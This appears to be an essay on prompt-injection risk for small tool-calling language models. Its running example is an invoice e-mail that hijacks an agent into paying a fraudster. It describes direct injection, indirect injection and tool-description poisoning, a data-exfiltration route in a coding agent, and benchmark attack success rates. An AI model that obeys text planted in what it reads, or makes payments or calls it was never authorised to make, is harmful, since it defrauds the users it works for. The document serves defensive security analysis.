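# Do small language models that call tools need external guardrails? The evidence from attack success rates

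## Small models as tool-calling agents, and what a guardrail outside the model is

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a request and produces a tool call, a structured output that names a function such as "read e-mail" or "send payment" and fills in its arguments. The surrounding program then runs the function. Read calls only fetch data, while write calls send, pay, delete or book something and do the lasting damage when they go wrong.

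Many of these agents now run on small models, though there is no fixed definition of "small". *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) puts the usual range at 1 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be useful. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. The safety question is whether such a model should be allowed to make calls that change data without a check outside the model that can refuse them. Answering it requires knowing where in the program a check could go.

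### One request through the loop

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the latest invoice e-mail from a printing firm. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, sets out the exchange between application and model, and the invoice request passes through it like this:

1. The application sends the model the request together with a list of tools, say `read_email`, `send_email` and `send_payment`. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes and their types.
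2. The model replies with a proposed call: `read_email`, with the identifier of the message.
3. The application executes the call. The model itself has produced only text.
4. The application adds the result, here the text of the e-mail, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer or proposes another call, and the cycle repeats for as long as the task needs.

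Now suppose the e-mail contains a fraudster's instruction to pay the money into a different account. The model receives it at step 4, mixed in with the other text. One model will ignore the instruction and write the summary, but another will propose `send_payment` with the fraudster's account number. The application will execute that call, as it did the earlier harmless one, unless something stops it between proposal and execution.

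The tools often run on someone else's server. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, the application fetches the tool list from the server and sends calls back to it (*Tools*, 2026). The model chooses which tool to call. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, so an application that offers no way to do this still conforms.

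### Why deployers choose small models

Developers usually choose small models for tool-calling agents because they cost less to run. In a position paper from NVIDIA, which has an interest in the matter, Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured cost per completed task. Ministral-3 8B on a desktop Mac cost about a tenth of a cent and took 7 seconds, compared with 3.3 cents and 41 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5. Ministral completed 55% of the tasks and GPT-5 about 60%.

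A small model can also run on the office's own machine, where it works without an internet connection and doesn't send the invoice to an outside company. Fine-tuning it takes only a few GPU-hours. But when the model runs locally, no hosting company's filters check its tool calls, so the deployer has to build any checks.

Small models have become good at the simplest kind of tool use. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 on 30 tasks grouped by difficulty, scored mostly by ordinary code. On tasks that need a single call, Gemma 4 E4B, in the 4-billion-parameter class, succeeded in 96% of runs, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 in 88%, and GPT-5 in 98%. Among models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, the best success rate fell to 84% on chains of two calls, 56% where the next step depended on an intermediate result, and 16% on long plans under standing constraints.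 GPT-5, now a year old, managed 10% on those long plans. With five tasks per difficulty level, these figures are rough, but the decline on harder tasks is clear enough.

Deployers can take advantage of that pattern by giving small models only the easy calls. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* with a home-automation agent that switches real devices. They sent its three simpler kinds of call to local models of at most 12 billion parameters and left planning and code-writing to a large hosted model. Accuracy over 280 test cases fell from 95.4% to 93.9%, and the cost fell by 82%.

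Summarising an invoice belongs at the easy end of the ladder. So, unfortunately, does the fraud, because paying a stranger takes one well-formed call.

### Three places to plant an instruction

Attackers can get text in front of the model by three routes, and a defence that closes one may leave the others open.

In *direct prompt injection*, the malicious instruction is in the request itself. The fraudster would need access to the agent's chat window or to a web form that feeds it. In *indirect prompt injection*, the instruction is in data that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. The planted invoice is an example, and the fraudster needs only the victim's e-mail address. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

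*Tool poisoning* puts a malicious instruction in the description or code of a tool offered to the agent. OpenAI says its system inserts function definitions into the system message, the standing instructions sent with every request. A poisoned description therefore reaches the model before it opens any e-mail, even if it never calls the tool. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional labels that describe how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, an attacker could label a harmful tool "read-only" to get it past a check that relies on that label.

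Most experiments test only some of these attacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a study of defences for small agents, assumes that the user, the tools and their documentation are honest and that the attacker controls only what the tools return. That assumption is reasonable for the invoice, but it leaves tool poisoning untested, so a perfect score under it is no evidence that a defence works against a malicious tool.

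### Where a defence can stand

The table shows where the main defences act in the loop. An "external" defence is outside the agent's own model and can block, change or hold a call or an output. "Post-hoc filtering" is a narrower term for using a second model or ordinary code to check what the agent's model has already produced.

| Defence | Where it acts | In the invoice case | External? | Post-hoc filtering? |
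|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In the model's weights, before deployment | The model learns to ignore instructions inside e-mails | No | No |
| Prompt wording | In the text the model reads | Markers surround the e-mail, or the user's request follows it again | No | No |
| Input filter | Between a request or tool result and the model | A classifier flags the e-mail and aborts the run | Yes, if it can stop the run | No |
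| Guard model on calls | Between proposal and execution | A second model judges the payment suspicious | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic monitor | Between proposal and execution | Code refuses a payee whom the user never named | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval | Between proposal and execution | The worker sees the payee and declines | Yes | No, a person decides |
| Sandbox | During execution | The agent's process has no connection to the bank | Yes | No, it limits effects without judging the call |

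Training and prompt wording make the model less likely to propose the payment, but if it does propose it, the application is no less likely to execute it. External checks don't make the proposal less likely, but they can block the payment before the application executes it. They also mean the deployer doesn't have to rely on a model to authorise its own calls after it has read the attacker's text.

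The categories overlap. The same classifier can serve as an input filter when it reads the e-mail and as a guard on calls when it reads the proposed payment. A deterministic monitor may also be less reliable than its name suggests. Xu and colleagues tested several systems in which code strictly enforces a policy, but the agent's own model writes that policy, so the protection depends on how well the model writes it.

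Human approval may well be the safest entry in the table for rare, expensive actions. Sharma and Mehta suggest putting payment tools behind either a second verifying model or a person who approves and denies calls. Under the Model Context Protocol, applications should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A prompt that reads only "Allow payment?" would not help the office worker much, because the account number is the only suspicious part of the payment.

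### A valid call and an authorised call

Developers already check a proposed call against the tool's schema before executing it. Suppose `send_payment` requires a recipient (text) and an amount (a number). The fraudulent call names a real tool and supplies both values in the right types, so it passes the check and the bank's software will accept it. Constrained decoding, a technique that lets a model emit only output of the permitted form, would not prevent the fraud either, because it only guarantees that the call is well formed.

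Some common measures of agent quality have the same limitation. Sharma and Mehta recommend tracking schema validity and the executable-call rate, which is the share of calls whose arguments satisfy the schema. Both are sensible measures of reliability, but the payment to the fraudster counts as a success on both.

A stricter schema could limit the recipient field to accounts that the office has paid before, but the model could still choose the wrong account from that list. Models made a similar error in the home-automation study, where nobody was attacking the agent. Kasnesis and colleagues gave nine models requests for devices that did not exist at the site, many of which existed at the other test site. The right response was to do nothing. One small model, Gemma 4 E2B, acted on 87.2% of these requests. Across all the models, these requests produced 70 device calls, and 53 of them (76%)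 named a real device at the site, but the wrong one. A list of permitted devices would have allowed all 53. It would have pushed the model to choose a real device in the other 17 cases, unless the list included "no action".

Authorisation is a separate check on whether a call is allowed, given who is making it and for what purpose. The Model Context Protocol requires servers both to validate all inputs and to implement access controls. It also warns that an identifier for a stored object, such as a shopping basket, is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's rights on every call. But access control doesn't catch the invoice fraud either. The agent uses the credentials of the office worker, who is allowed to make payments, so the request reaches the bank's server as a customer paying a bill.

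The user asked for a summary, so nothing in the request justifies the payment. One crude way for the application to prevent such calls is to withhold tools that the task does not need, which here include the payment tool. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so in those cases the check has to examine the arguments. The monitor that Xu and colleagues built sets two separate conditions for a write call. The arguments must match the schema, and every argument that determines whom or what the call affects must equal a value stated in the user's request.

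That rule is hard to apply in one common case. If the worker says "pay the attached invoice", the real account number appears only in the e-mail, which is also where a fraudster would put a false one, so the system can't tell them apart by inspecting the request. Xu and colleagues' system asks the user to confirm, which is safe but interrupts them.

### How studies count success and failure

Four measures recur in the experiments. Take an invented test of the invoice agent, with 50 ordinary tasks and 200 attack trials.

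The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the percentage of attack trials in which the attack succeeds. If an agent makes the fraudulent payment in 30 of 200 attack trials, the ASR is 15%. What counts as success depends on the study's scorer.

*Benign utility* is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. If it completes 40 of 50, its benign utility is 80%. *Utility under attack* is the same share with an attack present, so 130 of 200 would be 65%. Debenedetti and colleagues count a trial towards utility under attack only if the agent does the user's task without any adversarial side effect, so an agent that writes a perfect summary and then pays the fraudster gets no credit.

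The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate calls that the guardrail blocks. If it blocks 20 of 400 legitimate calls, the rate is 5%. These errors add up when a task needs many calls. With ten legitimate calls per task and independent errors, the guardrail would interrupt about 40% of legitimate tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

An ASR means little without a utility figure beside it, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. In tests by Kasnesis and colleagues, Qwen3.5 0.8B answered all 116 device-control cases with the same empty list, so it never switched on a device it should have left alone but also never carried out a legitimate command.

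Several of the experiments on small models use AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel agency) with 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some of which take up to 18 calls. One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal in the same setting is to send money to the attacker's account. The attacks are indirect injections, inserted at placeholders in e-mails, files and web pages. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in its setting gave 629 security cases in the first version; version 1.2.2 has 949. After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks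 in Agentic Environments* (2026), the environment also runs attacker goals on their own as ordinary requests, which shows whether a model can carry them out at all.

The large models available in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack present. Xu and colleagues later reported 93.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, 90.7% for Qwen3.5-4B and 81.4% for Gemma-4-12B, without added defences. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of similar size, solved 20.6%. An agent that completes so few tasks may have a low attack success rate only because it rarely completes the attacker's task either.

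## The argument from system design for checking calls outside the model

The case for an external check starts from the way developers build agents, so it doesn't depend on any particular attack success rate. It has four steps:

1. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which is which.
2. The model's resistance to a planted instruction is therefore statistical. It may refuse nearly every time, but nobody can guarantee that it will refuse the next time.
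3. Some calls do harm that nobody can undo.
4. Authority over those calls should therefore lie in a component that injected text cannot persuade.

The fullest recent statement of this argument is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, other firms and several universities. They treat the model as an untrusted component and assume nothing about how it will behave. They accept that a more robust model reduces how much the other defences must do, but argue that security must not depend on the model's robustness alone.

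### How well the steps hold

Hardly anyone disputes that language models receive instructions and data in a single stream. Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Ordinary computers have a similar weakness because they keep programs and data in the same memory, so attackers can smuggle in code as data. Operating systems reduce the risk by making an area of memory writable or executable, but not both. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws this comparison and finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models. A model also can't protect itself by ignoring any text that changes its behaviour, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, legitimate evidence changes its behaviour too. The total on a genuine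 invoice, for example, should affect the summary.

The move from a shared stream to merely statistical resistance is less secure. A human clerk also reads the invoice and the fraudster's note as one run of text, and a model could in principle learn to sort the two perfectly. What supports the step is a record of failure. Persistent attackers have kept getting past delimiters, special training and detectors, and the position paper offers the claim that they always will as a conjecture. That is probably enough for a deployer who has to decide this year, but it is an induction from experience and new evidence could overturn it. (Offices don't rely on the clerk's judgement alone either. Many require a second signature on large payments.)

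Developers can make some harmful calls reversible by holding payments for a day or moving deleted files to a bin, but they cannot undo the leak of a customer list. The argument therefore applies mainly to disclosures, completed payments and other irreversible actions, and much less to an unwanted calendar entry, which can be deleted.

The earlier steps don't show that the outside component can tell an authorised payment from a fraudulent one, or that it costs less than the losses it prevents, and the conclusion depends on both. The position paper acknowledges that turning a user's request into a correct policy is an open research problem. A guard model that reads the fraudster's e-mail is also a language model, and the e-mail can manipulate it too, so the argument favours ordinary code over a second model.

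### Where the argument comes from

Computer security researchers reached this position half a century ago. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

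All three requirements apply to the invoice agent. If the agent can edit the list of approved payees, the list offers no protection. The position paper describes a similar failure in ChatGPT's Mac application, where text from an untrusted page got into the store of the user's "memories" and the application then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. If any route to the bank skips the monitor, the attacker will use it. The size requirement is the hardest for guard models to meet. Anderson faulted a commercial operating system for having 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check. A guard model with a billion parameters may still be useful, but nobody can inspect it in the way he required.

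*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, several of which apply to agents that call tools. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. *Least privilege* means giving each program only the permissions its job needs, so an agent writing a summary would not have access to the payment tool. *Fail-safe defaults* means blocking any action that the system has no reason to permit, which favors a list of approved payees over a list of known fraudsters. If a supplier is missing from the approved list, it goes unpaid and complains, whereas a payment to a fraudster missing from the other list goes through and may go unnoticed. Requiring a second signature on a payment is an example of *separation of privilege*, which requires two keys held by different people.

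*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the closest precedent for prompt injection, an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who knew the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

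The compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. To name the billing file as the output file, the user would have had to hand over a capability for it, which the user did not have. *Kairos* (2026), a system for enforcing security at an agent's boundary, applies the same diagnosis to an injected agent, which serves the attacker within the authority its sandbox grants. The invoice agent has the office worker's right to pay, and the fraudster supplies the payee. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

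The argument from system design is weakest when it comes to setting permissions. A compiler or a phone app does a fixed kind of job, so its developer can write down its permissions in advance. An agent gets its job from a sentence the user types, and the job may change halfway through, so a person or a program has to turn that sentence into permissions each time.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

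A statistical defence has to hold every time the attacker tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 16.7%, ten attempts succeed at least once about 84% of the time. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Willison complains that vendors advertise guardrails that catch "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade. The formula shows why, since ten attempts that each have a 5% chance of success will succeed at least once 40% of the time. For a bank transfer, at least one success is the right measure because a fraudster needs only one payment. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies attempts to talk chatbots out of their safety rules, also considers a stricter measure that requires every attempt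 to succeed.

It is doubtful, though, that attempts are independent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that the formula holds, with *p* as the average rate, when each attempt falls on a freshly drawn target, but not when the attacker keeps trying the same target and targets differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose a third of offices have agents that obey a certain e-mail half the time, and the rest have agents that never obey it. The average success rate is still 16.7%. But a fraudster who sends the e-mail ten times to one randomly chosen office succeeds in about 33% of cases, not the 84% that the formula gives, because two thirds of offices never obey the e-mail however often it is sent.

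Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B with a warning in its prompt. Their best fixed attack succeeded 77% of the time on one attempt. By the formula, that would rise to practically 100% after ten attempts. They calculated 85% from each task's own success rate, because on some tasks the model hardly ever obeyed the attacker. In a separate test of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, using a summarising task, repeated attempts were close to independent. The model obeyed the most effective wording half the time, and they estimated a success rate of 99.6% over ten attempts, or 93.6% if the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

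So for a fixed attack on one target, the formula tends to overstate the risk. It tends to understate the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because it assumes that *p* is constant, while someone who rewrites the message after every refusal is trying to raise it. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a contest in which teams attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The spread around the 89 was ±426. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 89, so some teams were evidently much better than others. A success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks may be a poor guide to how often the best teams would succeed.

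The expected number of successful attacks doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. Ten attempts with an average success rate of 16.7% produce 1.7 successes on average, whether those are spread evenly across offices or concentrated in a few. A bank or insurer that covers many deployments would care more about that number than about the chance of at least one success.

### Removing the danger instead of checking for it

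The most direct objection is that a well-designed agent's calls don't need checking. If the agent never reads untrusted text, attackers can't use that text to give it instructions, and if it has no consequential tools, following such instructions does little damage. In the best-known version of this advice, Willison tells users who assemble their own tools to avoid the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an agent with all three lets an attacker steal the data.

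Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

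This is right for an agent that only summarises invoices, because taking `send_payment` away is better than checking its use. But it is easy to believe that an agent meets the condition when it doesn't. Willison warns that any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, can send data out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran one network command without asking. An attacker could therefore extract a developer's secrets by hiding an instruction in a code file. Read literally, the trifecta also does not cover the invoice fraud, which needs untrusted text and a payment tool but no private data. Meta's wording covers it because a bank account is a sensitive system.

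Keeping attackers out also does not prevent a model's own mistakes. The home-automation agents described earlier switched the wrong devices when nobody was attacking them. In attack-free runs by Aljumaily and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with no defence made unauthorised calls 40% of the time, though the 7-billion-parameter model made none.

Meta's example suggests that the disagreement is only partly real. Its e-mail agent can give up free external communication by sending only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft. Both are external checks on a write call. The Rule of Two therefore exempts many agents from the argument, but it leads to the same conclusion for an agent that has to read strangers' e-mail and pay bills.

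### Training the model until it is safe enough

Some people would accept all of this and still focus on improving the model. No security mechanism is perfect, and businesses already tolerate some payment fraud. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the *work factor*, a principle from physical security that compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. If training made injections succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and an attacker could gain at most a small refund, a monitor might well cost more than it saved. Meta's rule leaves room for this, since it applies only until research solves the problem.

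I think the position is reasonable when the stakes are low but hard to establish when they are high. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attack trials for each defence and model. Even if no attack succeeds in 156 trials, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row, and the result would cover only attacks like those in the test, while real attackers can try others. In earlier work that Aljumaily and colleagues summarise, adaptive attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero.

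Training may also protect against some calls better than others. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found fewer successful injections for destructive actions, such as deleting a file, than for sending e-mails or changing permissions. According to the paper, safety training appears to suppress destructive calls more reliably. If models have mainly learned to avoid calls that look dangerous, they may be less likely to refuse an injected request to pay an invoice, which looks like everyday office work.

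### What checks cost, and what they hide

A check that blocks bad calls will also block some good ones. CaMeL, a system that extracts the plan from the user's request and enforces rules at each call, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. In a sponsored SC Media article, a security vendor argues against its own commercial interest that pilot projects fail when companies constrain agents until they are useless.

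False confidence may be the more serious drawback. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence. A deployer who has installed a monitor may give the agent tools they would otherwise have withheld. Human approval has a similar problem because, as Meta acknowledges, people click through warnings.

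These are good reasons to check few calls and check them well. The model can read the invoice freely, while a payment to a new account waits for confirmation, so the worker is interrupted only when a mistake would be expensive. These reasons are weaker grounds for having no check, because a deployer can be just as overconfident about a well-trained model. Aljumaily and colleagues contrast a defence in the prompt, which rests on the claim that the model is unlikely to obey an attacker's instructions, with a monitor, which rests on a bounded set of permitted actions that an outsider can read and object to.

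### Privileges or size

None of the four steps involves the size of the model. A very large model can lose money if it has a payment tool, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that only looks up the weather can't. On this view, rules should depend on which tools a model can call rather than on whether it is small.

This objection seems correct to me. Size does affect how often attacks succeed, but not in a dependable direction. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's call in 86% of trials and the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 67%. One plausible reason is that the smaller model more often fails to produce a usable call of any kind, including the attacker's. Its output was empty or unreadable in 13% of attack trials, compared with 1% for the larger model. Running a small model locally, without a hosting company's filters, makes it more likely that nobody has built a check, but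 it doesn't change which tools need one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue for guardrails on small models often fail to distinguish the claims that small models are vulnerable, that an external check is necessary, and that an external check is sufficient.

Vulnerability should be measured by attack success rates under adaptive attacks, reported alongside how well the model performs its tasks when it is not under attack. The claim that small models are more vulnerable also requires a comparison with larger ones. Even a 90% attack success rate would not settle whether an agent needs external guardrails, because the agent might have no tools worth attacking.

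External guardrails are necessary for a given set of tools if everything a deployer could do inside the model would leave more risk than the deployer can accept. Failures of trained models under adaptive attack are evidence that guardrails are necessary. A model that had a payment tool and no external check, yet withstood a long campaign by skilled attackers, would be evidence against this, as would a redesign that did the same job without the tool. A monitor's excellent score shows that one remedy works, but it isn't evidence of necessity because it doesn't show that the others fail.

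The claim that checks outside the model are sufficient is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an AgentDojo bill that tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. A monitor that allows payments only to the user's known billers stops the attack. But in another case, a list of permitted web domains fails to stop a data leak, because the images the agent requests can still vary with the private data. All eleven real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involved information going where it should not, and a payee list does not control that. Supporting the claim is much harder. Anderson observed that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. A monitor's security is also unknown, even if its attack success rate is zero, unless someone has checked that every route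 to the tools passes through it and that its rules forbid what the user would want forbidden.

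## Attack success rates measured on small tool-calling models

Across several kinds of test, reported attack success rates for small models with no added defence range from 0% to 95%. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because the tests differ in where the attacker's text appears, how far the agent must get before reaching it, and what counts as success.

### One call, three routes

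Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) ran the simplest of these tests in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*. They gave four open models 172 queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. Each query required only one call, with the right arguments, to one of several tools. The models could also read each tool's code, as they might in a company that hosts its own. The attacker always wanted the model to call an extra function with a neutral name, whose code tries to delete a database table. An attack succeeded if the model chose that function with the required argument.

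The attacker could deliver text by direct injection or by tool poisoning, which placed the text either in the tools' descriptions alone or in both their descriptions and code.

| Model | Correct calls, no attack | ASR, direct injection | ASR, poisoned descriptions | ASR, poisoned descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 84% | 56% | 12% | 1% |
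| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 58% | 23% | 2% |

Of the four models, Qwen3 8B was the best at the job and also the easiest to hijack. IBM's two Granite models are the same size and one release apart, but have opposite weaknesses. Granite 3.3 followed none of the direct injections but about half of the poisoned tool descriptions, while Granite 3.2 followed more than half of the direct injections and few of the poisoned descriptions. A deployer who tested only direct injection would choose Granite 3.3 and might then connect it to an untrusted tool server, exposing it to poisoned descriptions.

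These rates are high partly because the model reads the malicious text on every trial and one simple call completes the attack. The zero rates are limited evidence of resistance because each route used a single fixed wording, and other wordings might succeed much more often.

*Adversarial Reasoning Manipulation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a mean ASR of 52.1% for four open models on 300 samples. Its attacks included direct injection, false content in the agent's stored memory, and manipulation spread over several turns of conversation. The most and least vulnerable models were 23.5 percentage points apart. If each model counts equally in the mean, the least vulnerable one must have had an ASR between about 35% and 46%. The study attributes the spread to the quality of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. That may be right, but the four models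 also differ in many other ways. A mean can also hide large differences between models. Direct injection in the test by Dolcetti and colleagues also averaged 52%, across models with rates as far apart as 0% and 94%.

### Fifteen models facing the same injections

The invoice fraud takes more than one step, because the agent has to find and open the e-mail before the fraudster's text can affect it. AgentDojo's tasks work the same way, and Xu and colleagues ran 15 open models through them with no defences. Thirteen of the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are larger models included for comparison. Each model faced 929 attack episodes in which the attacker's goal required a tool call. The injections all followed one published template, and the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

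Attackers succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 episodes, or 16.7%. For the 13 small models alone, the rate was 15.2%. The table's last column divides each model's attack success rate (ASR) by the share of ordinary tasks it completed when not under attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks (of 929) | ASR | ASR ÷ tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 357 | 38.4% | 0.47 |
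| Granite-4.2-8B | 75.3% | 296 | 31.9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B (reference) | 66.0% | 278 | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (reference) | 90.7% | 211 | 22.7% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 191 | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 181 | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 61.9% | 156 | 16.8% | 0.27 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 52.6% | 131 | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 115 | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 72.2% | 115 | 12.4% | 0.17 |
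| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 114 | 12.3% | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 75 | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 63 | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 33 | 3.6% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 6 | 0.6% | 0.02 |

Model size alone predicts little about ASR, which ranges from 3.6% to 31.9% among the four models with about 8 billion parameters. Task completion predicts it somewhat better. Ranking the 15 models by tasks completed and by ASR gives a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-9B do better than this pattern suggests, and Qwen3-8B does worse.

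Xu and colleagues varied the attack on eight of the models. An attacker who could also name the right tools succeeded in 17.5% of episodes, hardly more than the 16.9% without that knowledge. When the attacker only wanted the agent to fetch a web address, the ASR was 51% (85 of 168), though the comparison is loose because these episodes cover different tasks from the main test. Fetching a page is a read call, so a deployer who guards only write calls would miss this attack, even though it uses one of the web requests that Willison warned can send data out.

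### How the rates change with size

Within two model families, the attack success rate rises with each increase in model size. For Qwen3, it rises from 6.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, through 12.4% and 19.5%, to 29.9% at 32 billion. For Gemma 4, it rises from 0.6% to 8.1% to 38.4%.

A second benchmark shows the same trend up to 9 billion parameters. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, tested five Qwen models on DTap, a platform of simulated applications for attacking agents. They used seven of its fourteen domains, including telecoms, travel, finance and medicine. Without any guardrail, the models performed as follows:

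| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | ASR, direct injection | ASR, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.2% | 46.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.9% | 53.1% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.8% | 71.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 74.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.9% | 40.3% | 28.3% |

The smallest model's figures are less certain because a third of its episodes (869 of 2,611) have no score, compared with 3% to 6% for the other models. Episodes across the benchmark went unscored for reasons such as the conversation exceeding the model's context window or the automated judge failing. But even if every unscored direct attack on the 0.8-billion-parameter model had succeeded, its success rate for direct attacks would have been about 61%, still below the 4-billion-parameter model's.

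The trend reverses when nobody is attacking. Sankar and colleagues also ran the five models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written company policy. A judge model found a policy-breaking call in 14% to 15% of episodes with the two smallest models and in 5% to 8% with the three larger ones. An external check may therefore mostly catch the agent's own mistakes at 1 or 2 billion parameters, and have more successful hijackings to stop at 9 billion.

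### Why an abler model can be easier to hijack

An indirect injection succeeds only if three things happen in turn, so the ASR is the product of three probabilities:

ASR = P(reaches the text) × P(obeys it, having reached it) × P(carries out the call, having obeyed)

For the attack to succeed, the invoice agent must open the fraudster's e-mail, decide to follow its instruction, and produce a working `send_payment` call with the fraudster's account number in the right field. The first and third steps take ordinary competence, so a better model is better at them even when the fraudster benefits.

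Suppose a weak model opens the e-mail containing the attack half the time, follows the injected instruction in 60% of those cases, and then completes the payment correctly in 30% of attempts. Its ASR is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. A stronger model that opens the e-mail 95% of the time, follows the instruction in 40% of those cases, and completes 90% of the payments has an ASR of 34%, even though it is less likely to follow the instruction once it has opened the e-mail.

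*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* isolates the first factor. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, each of which takes three tool calls, and moved the injection from one tool result to the next. With the injection in the first result, the ASR was 60%. It fell to 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and zero in the fourth and fifth. It would be easy to conclude that models grow more careful as a task goes on, but the run-by-run counts point elsewhere:

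| Position of the injection | Never reached it | Reached it and resisted | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
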